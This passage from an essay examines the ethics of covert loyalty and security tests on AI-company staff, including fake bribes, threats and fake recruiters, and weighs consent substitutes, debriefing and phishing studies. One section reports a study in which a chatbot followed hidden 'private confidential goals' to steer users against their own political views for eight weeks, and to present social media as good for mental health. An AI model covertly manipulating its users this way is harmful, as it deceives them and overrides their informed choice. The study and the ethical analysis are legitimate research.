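People who agree to the bribe in the test face guilt and probable dismissal, and their reputation may follow them to other companies in a small industry. Those who refuse may lie awake believing that a criminal group knows their name and workplace, and wondering what it will try next. The test can also cast suspicion on loyal people. If it ends as soon as an engineer says "yes", it can't distinguish someone who accepted from someone who pretended to agree, hoping to learn more before going to the security team.

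The threat test is unusual in that it harms even employees who respond correctly. An employee who goes straight to the security team has still spent some hours believing that a parent is in danger. Others might hire a lawyer, or confess an affair to their spouse to leave the blackmailer nothing to reveal, and explaining the test afterwards cannot undo the confession. The test may also frighten a parent abroad, who is not an employee.

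Losing a job is the most serious harm common to the first three tests, and its likelihood depends on who sees the results. HHS included a similar case, a study of diversity training that asked workers about their supervisors. The committee thought the main danger was that workers might lose their jobs if someone revealed their answers, and that low-ranking and temporary workers were more exposed. By the same reasoning, a developer should worry more about contractors and staff on work visas. A dismissed engineer on a US H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

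By the committee's reasoning, dismissal would count as a harm of the test, even though a security team may feel that someone who tries to sell secrets deserves it. The committee considered a study of memory and attention in cocaine users. The memory tests were harmless, but being identified as users could have cost participants their jobs or led to prosecution. The committee counted those harms even though the participants were breaking the law, and treated the legal danger they already lived with as irrelevant. It thought strict confidentiality would probably bring the study below the threshold.

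### Evidence from deceived students

Most of the evidence on whether deception harms people comes from university students. Smith and Richardson (1983), in *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research*, surveyed 464 undergraduates about the psychology experiments they had taken part in that term. Some felt harmed, but effective debriefing seemed to remove the negative effects they perceived. Students who had been deceived rated their experience more favourably than those who had not, perhaps because deceptive experiments tend to be more interesting.

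When Rubin challenged the study, *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception. Reply to Rubin* stressed that the survey had measured students' general impressions of all the experiments they had taken part in, not the effects of particular manipulations. A board therefore can't use the survey to estimate how many people a fake bribe would harm.

Later work suggests that the kind of deception matters. Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013), in *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, studied misleading instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter. Only the unprofessional behaviour damaged people's mood or their trust in psychologists. Other experiments indicate that deceived people become more suspicious, and that this changes how some of them behave afterwards. There is less evidence that the suspicion spreads to people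 who were not deceived.

These findings are mildly encouraging for the contact test, but they may not carry over to employees. The students had signed up for experiments and knew they were in one. They usually had little at stake and could leave the experimenter behind when the session ended. An employee sees the deceiver's colleagues every day and depends on the deceiver's employer for income. Suspicion probably also spreads faster among coworkers than among strangers who visit a laboratory one at a time.

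An employer also could not easily repeat the survey on its own staff. An employee who has just failed a loyalty test has good reason to say that everything is fine, as the students in the burglary study had, while students who answer a survey lose nothing by telling a researcher that an experiment upset them.

### The same test with and without names

How the results are used can matter more than the deception. In an example with invented figures, a developer runs the information test on 400 employees, and 5% of them, or 20 people, go along with it. Each person who is seriously upset counts as one point, and each person who loses a job counts as 50.

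This example assumes that the test upsets 30% of the 20 employees who went along and 5% of the rest, whether or not managers get names. If an outside firm reports only totals, each of the 20 has a 1% chance of losing their job because their name leaks. If managers get names, they dismiss half of the 20. They also dismiss one in 200 of the other employees after misreading their behaviour, for example when someone was playing along to gather evidence.

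| Expected harm | Totals only | Managers get names |
|---|---|---|
| Distress among the 20 who went along | 6 points | 6 points |
| Distress among the other 380 | 19 points | 19 points |
| Lost jobs among the 20 | 0.2 people, 10 points | 10 people, 500 points |
| Lost jobs among the other 380 | none | 1.9 people, 95 points |
| **Total** | **35 points** | **620 points** |

The version with names does about 18 times as much harm, though every employee received the same messages. The ratio depends on the weights, and falls to about five if a lost job counts for only 10 points.

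A board would compare these risks with those of daily life. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1% of their workers in an ordinary month. In the example, about 3% of the tested employees lose their jobs if managers are given names, which equals the risk from about three months of ordinary working life. If managers are given only totals, 0.05% lose their jobs, which equals the risk from about a day and a half. On these numbers, the anonymous version could at least arguably count as minimal risk to jobs, but the version with names could not.

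Anonymity protects staff less in the bribe test, where much of the harm is guilt about having said yes, and hardly at all in the threat test, where the harm is fear.

### How much a test can find out

Even a low-risk test must have risks that are reasonable in relation to the importance of the knowledge it is likely to produce. The bribe test does badly by this standard because the people it is meant to identify are rare.

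Suppose that 1% of staff would accept the bribe. If the developer tested 50 staff chosen at random, the chance that all 50 would refuse is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

If all 50 people refused, the result would not reassure the developer much. Even if 6% of staff would accept, 50 refusals in a row would happen about one time in 20, so the test cannot rule out a rate close to 6% at the usual standard of statistical confidence. In a company of 1,000 people, about 60 could still be willing to sell the model weights. The developer would have learned little, because it knew before the test that the number was probably between zero and a few dozen.

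A larger test of 300 people gives the developer about a 95% chance of finding at least one acceptance if the rate is 1%. But it exposes six times as many people to the harm, and 300 employees will not all keep quiet about a stranger offering half a million dollars. Once the story spreads, later refusals may show only that people have heard about the test.

Even 300 may be too few to show whether any employee would sell, which is the question that matters most to a security team because a single thief can do the harm. If only one of 1,000 employees would sell, the developer must approach 950 of them to have a 95% chance of reaching that person. Even when approached, that person might refuse that day or prefer a buyer who seems more trustworthy.

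The contact test can more easily produce a useful result because reporting or ignoring a message is common behaviour, and the result does not depend on anybody doing wrong. If about 30% of staff report odd messages, a test of 50 people measures the rate to within roughly 13 percentage points, and a test of 200 to within about 6. A developer with 400 staff could train half of them first and would have a good chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 30% to 44%.

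Australia's national research-ethics code, the National Health and Medical Research Council's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2025), requires researchers to state in plain language what question they want to answer, how their design will answer it and who stands to benefit. For the bribe test, a developer would have to write that it wants to know whether anyone would sell the weights, and that its design will probably not answer that question.

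The security team also cannot count each person it catches as a theft prevented. As Luck notes, entrapping people who were otherwise unlikely to offend prevents no crime, so the company may lose an engineer without becoming any safer.

### When the stakes are catastrophic

If a hostile state or criminal group stole the weights of a model that could break into power grids or help design a pathogen, the theft could harm millions of people. Compared with that, it can seem self-indulgent to worry that a test might embarrass 400 well-paid engineers who chose to work on a dangerous technology, or lead some of them to lose their jobs.

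The argument can also be made as an expected-value calculation. If a theft would do $1 trillion of damage and a harsh test lowered its probability by one in 10,000, the test would prevent $100 million in expected damage, or $250,000 for each of the 400 employees. Few people would value the distress a fake bribe causes one employee at that much.

That calculation leaves out consent. When people volunteer, a board weighs risk against benefit, and a valuable study may carry considerable risk. Researchers have been able to infect healthy volunteers with malaria to test vaccines because the volunteers understood and accepted the danger. For research without consent, the Common Rule requires that the risk be minimal, however valuable the study is.

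US regulations allow some exceptions. The University of Pittsburgh lists one for planned emergency research, which lets doctors test treatments on patients who are, for example, unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Those studies can be very risky, but the patients' lives are already in danger, they cannot be asked for consent in time, and the treatment must offer them some prospect of direct benefit. An employee who receives a fake bribe is healthy, could easily be asked for consent, and gets nothing from the test.

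Australia goes further for studies that aim to expose illegal activity. Its code normally allows a waiver of consent only for research with no more than low risk, but it drops that condition for these studies. An ethics committee instead decides whether the value of the exposure justifies the harm to the people exposed (NHMRC). The committee must also be satisfied about privacy and confidentiality, and the institution must later publish a summary of the project. This version of the code took effect on 23 June 2026, according to the NHMRC's *Human Research Ethics Application form update*.

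The exception is a poor fit for the bribe test. It makes most sense for wrongdoing that exists before the researcher arrives, such as a factory secretly dumping waste. In the bribe test, there is no illegal activity to expose until the employer proposes some.

The Australian exception does show that a serious code can weigh risks against benefits instead of setting a fixed limit on risk, and there are reasons to want this. Governments impose risks on people without their consent when the danger is great enough, as with quarantine and conscription. A fixed limit ignores the people outside the company whom a theft would hurt, and they have not consented to that risk either. Boards also disagree about what counts as minimal risk, so a strict limit can block a useful test just because the board reviewing it is more cautious than others.

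One reason to keep the ceiling is that the people who estimate the stakes are usually the people who want to run the test, and a large enough estimate would justify anything. The calculation above would justify the threat test as easily as the bribe test, and a slightly larger figure would justify threatening the engineers' children. Governments have made this kind of argument before. The CIA began its secret drug experiments when its officers believed that the country's survival was at stake.

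The sum also includes a benefit that nobody has shown the test to have. Requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights deceives nobody and protects the company against the would-be seller whom a sample of 50 will probably miss.

The ceiling could be wrong if a covert test would clearly prevent a disaster and nothing else would work. An employer should not base its plans on that case without evidence that it is in one. If that evidence concerns a particular person, the employer should talk to the police or an intelligence agency rather than survey its staff. Under the ceiling, any other employer that wants to run a harsher test has to ask employees whether they are willing to face one.

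## Agreeing in advance to be deceived

An employer can ask its staff whether they are willing to be approached by a fake recruiter, but telling them when the message will come or what name will be on it would ruin the test. The employer therefore cannot get full consent, but there are four main substitutes.

With *authorized deception*, the employer tells staff that it will or may mislead them, without saying how, and asks each person to agree. With an *opt-out*, it describes the study vaguely, perhaps as research on how staff use professional networking sites, and includes everyone who doesn't object. A *general notice* is a line in a contract or policy telling staff that the employer runs such tests. With *presumptive consent*, the employer asks a similar group of people whether they would have agreed to the test, and takes their answer as a guide to what the staff would want.

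| Substitute | What the employee knows | What the employee can refuse | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized deception | That someone will or may mislead them, and what the main risks are | The test, before it starts | Some extra suspicion, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree |
| Opt-out | That there is a study, but not that it involves deception | The study, without knowing what it really is | Little extra suspicion and probably few refusals |
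| General notice | That the company sometimes runs such tests | Usually only the job | Suspicion that probably fades between reminders |
| Presumptive consent | Nothing | Nothing | None |

### Permission to mislead

The idea of authorized deception comes mainly from medical ethics. In *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, Wendler (1996) asked when researchers may deceive people for the good of science or medicine rather than for those people's own good. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, applied the idea to studies in which researchers lie to patients about what is in a pill or cream. They argue that an explanation afterwards cannot replace permission beforehand. A researcher who explains a lie has still taken away the participant's choice, just as someone who pays for damage they caused has still infringed another person's rights.

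Their model consent form warns volunteers that the researchers have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study and will explain them at the end. It also assures volunteers that an independent committee has checked the form's account of the major risks and benefits. The researchers therefore cannot deceive volunteers about the major risks. A company running a bribe test on these terms would first have to tell employees that it might tempt them to agree to a crime, and what it would do to them if they agreed.

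Weaker wording is common. In one study of a stimulant drug, volunteers read that some of the information they received "may be inaccurate", though the researchers planned to lie to some of them about which substance they were taking. Miller and colleagues call this an understatement at best. Northwestern University tells its researchers to use authorized deception whenever possible, but its sample wording tells participants that the consent form is incomplete and that they may withdraw later, not that anyone will tell them something false. A developer that copied this wording would not be warning its staff that it planned to lie to them.

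The developer could easily write an honest notice for the contact test. It could tell staff that at some point in the next year, someone working for the company may write to them under a false name and offer them paid work. Managers would see only totals, and anyone could decline to take part.

### Whether a warning spoils the results

Experiments have mostly failed to find that people who expect a trick behave unnaturally, which is the usual worry. The experiments were small, though, and most of the subjects were students.

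Miller and colleagues describe two early studies of warning participants about deception. In 1974 Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students that they were about to receive painful electric shocks, and measured their anxiety, pulse and breathing. Some students had first heard that a few psychology experiments use deception, and they reacted no differently from the rest. In 1986 Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a real rape trial, with either a true or a false account of the verdict. Half the students had read in their consent form that the researchers might purposefully misinform them. The warning made no difference to how they assigned responsibility for the rape. But psychology students often expect deception, so the unwarned students may have been nearly as suspicious as the warned ones.

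Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the model wording on 40 adults, mostly students. They told participants they were studying a painkilling cream called Alevocaine, which was really a moisturizer. They applied heat to two patches of each person's forearm, one treated with "Alevocaine" and one with a "control cream", and secretly lowered the temperature on the Alevocaine patch so that the cream seemed to work. They then applied the same temperature to both patches, so any remaining difference in pain was a placebo effect.

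The fake painkiller reduced pain by 1.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who had read the warning and by 1.40 points among those who had not. Chance could easily have produced a gap of that size. Nine of the 20 warned people had wondered whether the drug was real, compared with seven of the 20 others. Nobody in either group refused to take part or withdrew their data afterwards.

The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The margin of error on the gap is about 1.2 points either way, so the warning could have halved the placebo effect without the researchers detecting it. Participants' preferences were mixed. Of the 20 who were warned, 13 clearly preferred having been warned, but only three of the 20 who were not warned wished they had been. Martin and Katz suggest that some in the second group may have played down their annoyance in front of the experimenter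 who had just deceived them.

These results probably don't carry over to tests with a fake recruiter. Suspicion may affect how much a hot probe hurts only indirectly, but the contact test measures suspicion almost directly, by counting how many people report an odd message. In the bribe test, a warning gives even a dishonest employee a good reason to refuse.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by making the warning permanent, because real spies will also be writing to staff who know that the company sends fake recruiters. If staff report 45% of odd messages while a standing notice is in force, that is the rate the company needs to know, and it matters little what they would have done had they never heard of the tests. A fresh warning distorts the results by making people more alert for a few weeks. The developer could therefore give the notice at hiring, repeat it once a year and spread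 the test messages over the months between. It could also measure how quickly the alertness fades by comparing staff reminded one month ago with staff reminded eight months ago.

Luck points out that stings still catch criminals who know about undercover police. This is a good argument if an employer wants to catch someone, since a sting can succeed even if many targets see through it. It is weaker if the employer wants to measure how many staff would take a bribe. If forewarned wrongdoers are careful and only the clumsy ones accept, the measured rate will be too low, and the employer won't know by how much.

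Luck adds that a warning may deter people. Deterrence makes the bribe test less informative but the company safer, because an employee who thinks that any buyer might be the security team has a reason to turn down real buyers too. The company can get this benefit without making any fake offers, provided it does not claim to run tests that it never runs. However, staff may dismiss a real approach as another test, so the notice should ask them to report every approach, including those they think are fake. It should also promise that tests will never involve threats, because an employee who mistook a real blackmailer for a colleague could come to serious harm.

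Refusals can also distort the results. If staff as a whole would report 30% of odd messages, but the fifth who decline the contact test would have reported only 15%, the developer will measure about 34%. It could tolerate an error of that size. If half the staff declined, the refusal rate would be a more important finding than the reporting rate. Miller and colleagues argue that if a warning cuts enrolment, this is evidence that people do not want researchers to deceive them, which casts doubt on deceiving them without a warning.

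### Opting out of something vague

Resnik and Finn, who defend phishing experiments, prefer an opt-out because letting people refuse a loosely described study preserves some choice without putting them on their guard.

An opt-out keeps most people in the study, since few answer a routine message. That helps the researcher, but someone who never opened the email has not agreed to take part. People who do read it may not learn what they need to know. An engineer might happily join a "study of professional networking" but object strongly to her employer posing as a headhunter.

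In a phishing experiment, the difference between what participants are told and what happens to them is one unwanted email. The difference is about as small in the contact test, but in the information test it is several weeks of false friendship, which nobody accepts by ignoring a notice about "networking".

A developer could tell staff plainly about the deception and still include everyone who does not object. For the contact test, this seems better than Resnik and Finn's vaguer version, because a standing notice would probably do little damage to the results and staff would know what they could refuse.

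### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A recent political experiment shows how much a broad warning can cover. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday use. For 1,422 of them, the researchers added a hidden instruction headed "Private confidential goals". Over eight weeks, the chatbot was to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

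All participants gave informed consent at the start. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, how to get set up, and that they might be exposed to persuasive information. The researchers' list of disclosures does not include the hidden instruction. The procedure lies between authorized deception and a vague opt-out. People actively signed up and knew that persuasion was possible, but they could reasonably have expected a few opinionated articles rather than an assistant secretly instructed to change their minds.

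The same consent apparently covered an earlier trial on the same platform. For about a week in July 2026, the researchers had the chatbot tell some participants that social media is good for mental health, without volunteering the harms. It was supposed to drop the subject if a participant showed distress. Participants' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of the shift remained three weeks later. Someone who did not mind one-sided arguments about welfare policy might have felt differently about ones concerning their health, but the warning gave them no way to consent to only the first.

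Research offices at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt from most federal rules. That would be surprising if they relied on the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, since eight weeks is far longer than the HHS advisory committee's guidance allows. Boards may accept long covert studies more readily than that guidance suggests, at least when people have signed up and the topic is mild.

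The hidden persuasion had very little effect, equivalent to about 1 percentage point of support, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The consent warning may have contributed to this, and Velez and colleagues mention it among the reasons a determined company might achieve more than they did. Because every participant received the warning, the experiment cannot measure its effect. The warning did not make people very watchful. On a five-point scale for whether the chatbot was "trying to persuade" them, participants with the persuasive chatbot gave it a rating only 0.13 points higher than participants with the ordinary one gave theirs.

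The chatbot experiment weakens the Zurich researchers' claim that disclosure would have made their Reddit study unfeasible, because Velez and colleagues obtained consent and still kept the persuasion hidden. But Velez's team had to build their own platform and pay people to use it, while the Zurich team wanted to study a forum that already existed.

A developer's notice about "security tests" could likewise cover one polite message this year and the offer of a $500,000 bribe the next. To prevent that, the developer would have to name the harshest test it intends to run.

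### A clause in the contract

A general notice is the easiest substitute to arrange, but it leaves employees the least choice. Luck, who suggested making consent to stings a condition of employment, also holds that proper consent must be sufficiently informed and free of improper coercion. In his example, people who choose to broadcast their home life online give up some privacy if nobody forced them into it and they know where the cameras are. Staff who have read only a clause about "measures to protect company assets" are not nearly that well informed.

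A commentary published by Information Security Buzz similarly advises against bribery tests for all but the organisations with the highest security needs. It says that employers who allow them must make staff clearly aware that testing may go this far. An AI developer might reasonably claim to be one of the exceptions, but it would still need to give its staff that warning.

Even a clear clause gives employees little freedom to refuse. A job applicant can turn down the offer, although few will do so over one paragraph in a long contract. Someone who joined before the company added the clause can refuse only by resigning. A general notice makes a test less of a shock and gives people a chance to object in general terms. But it is not the consent that research ethics requires, so an employer relying on it alone would still have to meet the conditions for a waiver.

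### Asking people who will not face the test

With presumptive consent, researchers ask people other than the employees who will be tested. Stanley Milgram suggested a version of it in 1977, in which researchers would describe a planned deception to a large group of people, ask whether they would find it acceptable, and go ahead only if enough of them did. The attraction for an employer is that none of the employees tested would know about it beforehand.

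The main evidence on whether workers would agree in advance to be deceived comes from two security specialists. In their conference talk *Équipe Rouge*, Wheeler and Iversen (2019) complained that their industry had little ethical guidance and asked how letting some employees deceive others affects a company's morale. They then surveyed more than 500 workers about tests ranging from threatening emails to attempted bribery and files planted on people's devices. ITPro's *Ethics of red team security testing questioned in new report* (2020) quotes their main finding, that respondents were "450% more likely to be morally fine" with running certain common tests on others than with facing tests themselves.

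The size of the gap is unclear because ITPro also reports that people on the receiving end are about four and a half times more likely to *object*. The two versions can give very different results. Suppose 90% of workers accept a test on other people. If acceptance is four and a half times lower when they are the targets, only 20% accept it. If objections are four and a half times higher, they rise from 10% to 45%, and 55% still accept it. The finding therefore does not show whether most workers would agree to be tested. It also covers only some of the tests in the survey, so it may not hold for bribery.

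On either reading, an employer can get the answer it wants by choosing which question to ask. If it asks whether companies should be allowed to test staff with fake recruiters, people tend to answer as if they were running the test. Presumptive consent requires asking instead whether they would agree to receive such an approach from their own employer, knowing who would see the result.

The answer also depends on who is asked. According to ITPro, workers in fields such as human resources and law were nine times more likely than security staff to object to receiving a phishing email, and four times more likely to object to testers targeting receptionists. A security team that polled only its own members would probably get one of the most favourable answers in the company. Testers also told the two researchers that executives, the most likely targets of real attackers, sometimes had themselves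 left out of tests to avoid the disruption. Though anecdotal, this suggests that some people refuse tests when they have the power to do so.

People may also agree to be deceived because they expect to pass the test. Nearly all the nurses who received Hofling's telephone order set out to obey it, although most of the nurses and students who only heard about it said they would refuse. Engineers who say they would not mind being offered a fake bribe are probably picturing themselves turning it down. A fairer survey would ask them to imagine that they had accepted the bribe and their manager had found out.

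Even a careful survey may not produce a clear answer. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, a study based on interviews with potential participants, found that only one of them, a psychiatrist, thought deception in research was intrinsically unethical. But the interviewees disagreed widely about the particular designs, with no consensus on any of them.

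If 70% of comparable engineers would accept a test, a developer with 400 staff would still be imposing it on about 120 people who would have refused, without knowing which ones. Presumptive consent is therefore better used to rule tests out than to approve them. An employer has a strong reason to drop a test if most people in a similar position object to it. If most agree, that supports the view that a waiver would not harm the staff's rights and welfare, but the employees themselves have not consented.

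### Whether an employee can say no

Authorized deception is the only one of the four that asks each person for a decision, so it depends the most on that person's freedom to refuse. The Belmont Report describes coercion as an overt threat of harm to get someone to comply, and undue influence as an improper reward or other improper pressure. It warns particularly about people in authority who urge a course of action on someone they can punish. An employer has that kind of power over its staff, especially those on work visas. Threatening to dismiss anyone who declined a recruitment test would be coercive. An employer that made no threat could still exert undue influence, because staff know it could punish them.

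The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for subjects who are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Its examples do not include employees, but review boards commonly treat an employer's own staff as vulnerable. The international guideline on good clinical practice explicitly includes junior hospital and laboratory staff, and employees of drug companies, among the people who may volunteer because they fear retaliation from their superiors.

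The usual safeguards separate the invitation from the chain of command. Standard 8.04 of the American Psychological Association's code requires psychologists who study their subordinates to protect them from adverse consequences if they decline or withdraw. Universities typically advise researchers to have someone with no authority over the employees invite them, to keep supervisors from learning who agreed, and to keep the decision out of appraisals and personnel files. The US Defense Department forbids superiors to influence their subordinates' decisions about joining a study. European data-protection regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely to their employer using their personal data.

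These safeguards were designed for studies of topics such as sleep or job satisfaction, where refusing to take part reveals very little, unlike refusing a loyalty test. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, so anyone who ignored the invitation was one of millions, and the researchers had no power over them. An engineer who refuses to be tested by fake recruiters is one of a few hundred, and the team she refuses may be the one that looks for disloyal staff.

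The team's suspicion would have some basis. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees would sell secrets, and that 6 of them opt out, along with 99 of the other 990. Someone who opted out then has about a 6% chance of being a would-be seller, compared with 1% for the staff as a whole. Refusal is therefore evidence, but a manager who assumed that everyone who refused would sell secrets would be wrong about 94% of them. The others might dislike being lied to, have had a stalker, or have relatives abroad and not want to be frightened about them. If employees expect refusal to draw suspicion, many will agree just to avoid it, and their agreement will mean very little.

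An employer can reduce the pressure to consent by never finding out who refused. An outside firm could collect the refusals under a contract that forbids it to pass them on. It could also leave out a third of the staff at random, so that not receiving a message wouldn't show that an employee had refused. The arrangement only works if staff believe in it, and that is a lot to ask when the company has just told them it will sometimes lie to them.

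If staff are free to refuse, consent can in principle permit harsher tests. A developer could describe the bribe test and its risks in full, leaving out only the date and the buyer's false name. A board might then not need to waive or alter the normal consent rules, in which case the minimal-risk limit would not apply. But the people most likely to take a bribe would also have the most reason to decline the test, so if volunteers turned down the bribe, that would reveal almost nothing about everyone else. The test would mainly be useful as practice. A volunteer who had met a fake buyer might recognize a real one sooner, and the company would find out whether its security team responds when staff call.

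## Debriefing and whether it repairs the harm

When a recruitment test ends, the employee still wrongly believes that the consultancy that paid for her trial report is a real firm and that the contact she came to like works there. Debriefing means telling her the truth. Sommers and Miller, quoted in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, give it four purposes: to remove the false beliefs, to try to relieve any distress, to justify the deception to the people it affected, and to let them withdraw their data, which restores a little of the choice they lost. A researcher can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, a single sentence may correct a belief but leave the person upset for weeks.

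### When researchers must tell people

Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce Standard 8.07 of the American psychologists' code, which requires researchers to explain a deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection. Researchers must also let people withdraw their data. Standard 8.08, in the copy hosted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, allows researchers to delay or withhold information for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that the study has harmed someone, they must try to limit the harm.

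The American Psychological Association's 2024 draft revision of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* keeps nearly the same deadline and lets researchers delay or withhold debriefing if the study's protocol justifies it. The draft was still on the programme for discussion at the association's August 2026 convention, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

An employer that sends out fake recruiters year after year could argue that its data collection never ends, so it never has to debrief anyone. It can follow the purpose of the rule by testing in rounds of, say, three months and debriefing everyone at the end of each round.

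Under the Government of Canada's more detailed *TCPS 2 (2022)*, researchers who did not ask for consent must explain why they could not, say why the research matters and respond to people's concerns, which they must also report to the ethics board. They should debrief people while people can still withdraw, before merging the data or removing names. In an anonymous contact test, the outside firm should therefore keep the names until a week or two after the debriefing, delete the results of anyone who objects, and only then destroy the list and pass on the totals, which would still be useful with a few results missing.

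A Canadian board can excuse researchers from debriefing if it would be impossible, impracticable or inappropriate, for instance because the explanation itself might do harm. The researchers must justify the exception and find another way to inform participants or their communities about the study, such as local media or a mailing. An employer with a good reason not to approach individuals would therefore still owe its staff a general account of the test.

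Some workplace experiments already do more than this. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a phishing experiment at a Dutch ministry, the researchers debriefed all the staff involved the day after the last fake email. They explained the experiment's purpose and design, how they had protected people's privacy, and where to send questions. They also assured staff that nobody who had filled in personal details would face consequences.

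### How well debriefing works

The students Smith and Richardson surveyed felt that good debriefing had removed the harm of deception, but experiments that measure the effects directly have had more mixed results.

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) told students that they had done well or badly at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, an unfamiliar task that supposedly showed how sensitive they were to other people. The researchers had fixed the scores in advance, and later told the students so. The students accepted this, but those who had "succeeded" still tended to rate their ability higher than those who had "failed". According to the abstract, the two experiments involved 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female.

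In the second experiment, other students who watched someone do the task and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of that person's ability. A fuller "process" debriefing, in which the researchers explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them, generally removed people's false beliefs about themselves.

An employer should pay particular attention to the observers. A manager might hear that an engineer sold information to the fake consultancy, then learn a week later that the tester had mixed up two names. The manager may sincerely accept the correction and still trust the engineer a little less. Withholding all names from the manager would be safer.

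False beliefs about the outside world seem easier to correct, provided the correction is specific. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed 373 students a video of a theft and used leading questions to suggest wrong details to some of them, such as that a woman's grey jacket was red. A week later, some of those given an ordinary debriefing still gave the wrong answer. In a second study, with 439 people, the effect of the suggestion disappeared when the debriefing named and described the false detail.

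Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found a similar pattern with misinformation about vaccines. Reading it raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in a comparison group. Standard debriefings worked better on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. For political misinformation, a more thorough debriefing gave people a detailed correction and made them click a button to affirm that they had seen false information. This raised the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. Some of that gain may not last, because people who have just affirmed that a claim is false are unlikely to endorse it moments later.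 Clayton and colleagues call for longer follow-ups.

Debriefing has worked fairly well in studies that followed people for a few days. In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants came to believe that an event the researchers had made up had happened to them. Fewer than 7% believed it straight after the debriefing, and 8% did three days later. *Debriefing works* reports that belief in fake news stories was lower a week after a detailed debriefing, though some people still had a "memory" of events they no longer believed in.

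A developer should therefore be able to convince most of its staff that a recruiter was fake. Few people will be as attached to an invented consultancy as they are to their political views. The notice should give the firm's name, the recruiter's name and the dates, since "we carried out some security tests this spring" would not tell an employee which of her messages were part of the tests. She also has to read the notice. Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) found in *Going Spear Phishing* that many employees did not read the training material that appeared immediately after a fake phishing email.

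Distress is harder to relieve. In six studies, Miketta and Friese (2019, *Debriefed but still troubled?*) gave people false and sometimes hurtful feedback about their intelligence, or about their attractiveness and likability. Written debriefings, in-person conversations and an exercise in which people wrote about their own values all helped somewhat, but people who had received bad feedback still felt worse than the others. A long and thorough personal debriefing worked best. Some of the emotional effects lasted two weeks or more.

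Miketta's (2018) doctoral thesis, *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, also studied people who had watched very disturbing film clips. Nobody had lied to them, so there was no false belief to correct, but some symptoms of stress remained almost three weeks later. Debriefing may therefore not repair all the harm done by the threat test. An employee who has spent a day believing that her father was in danger will be relieved to hear that he never was, but she may still sleep badly for some time.

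### The social phishing experiment

The best-known public reaction to debriefing followed an experiment at Indiana University in April 2005. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (*Social Phishing*, 2005) tested whether people were more likely to fall for a phishing email that seemed to come from a friend. They collected friendship data from social networking sites and sent students emails under their friends' names. The emails linked to a site that was clearly not the university's but asked for a university password. The researchers checked the passwords against the university's system without storing them.

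The researchers sent phishing emails to 921 people and used the names and addresses of another 810 as senders. The review board had waived consent, and all 1,731 people were involved without knowing it. Of 487 students who received an email that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password. In a comparison group, which received the same message from an invented stranger at the university, 15 of 94 (16%) did.

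Afterwards the researchers emailed all the participants an explanation and invited them to comment anonymously on a blog. It received 440 posts in three days, most of them supportive. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, and seven people asked the researchers to exclude them from the study. Some participants were furious. They called the experiment unethical, illegal or useless, and wanted the researchers fired, expelled or prosecuted. Many were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts. After a technology website linked to the blog, outsiders began to insult the students who had complained, and the researchers closed the blog.

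The low complaint rate, 30 out of 1,731 people, is a poor measure of how many were hurt. About 500 people gave away their passwords, counting those in a third version of the experiment that a coding error spoiled, and nobody admitted it on the blog. Many who posted said they would never fall for such a trick and were only speaking up for friends who had. If people will not admit anonymously to typing in a password, an employer can hardly expect employees to describe on a feedback form how it felt to accept a bribe. The employer would have to offer a private conversation to everyone it tested, so that nobody identified themselves by asking for one.

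The 810 "senders" are easy to forget. Some heard from puzzled friends and thought their computers had a virus. Some may have changed their passwords or installed new software unnecessarily, close to the end of term. Resnik and Finn consider social phishing more troubling than ordinary phishing experiments because it involves both the recipient and the friend without their consent. A fake recruiter who mentions a real colleague ("Priya suggested I get in touch") creates the same problem, and the employer would have to debrief Priya too.

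### The case for saying nothing

Most of the recipients at Indiana would probably never have learned of the experiment if the researchers had not told them. Peter Finn had reviewed phishing experiments for an ethics board, and Markus Jakobsson had helped to run them. In *Designing and conducting phishing experiments*, Finn and Jakobsson (2007) suggested that when such an experiment takes place in people's ordinary lives, the debriefing might itself harm them. If the researchers have kept everyone's information safe, the fake email has done almost nothing to its recipients, but in the debriefing they learn that someone fooled them. US regulations call for additional information afterwards only when it is appropriate, and Finn and Jakobsson questioned whether it was in these cases. They added that nobody recognizes an absolute right to know the truth.

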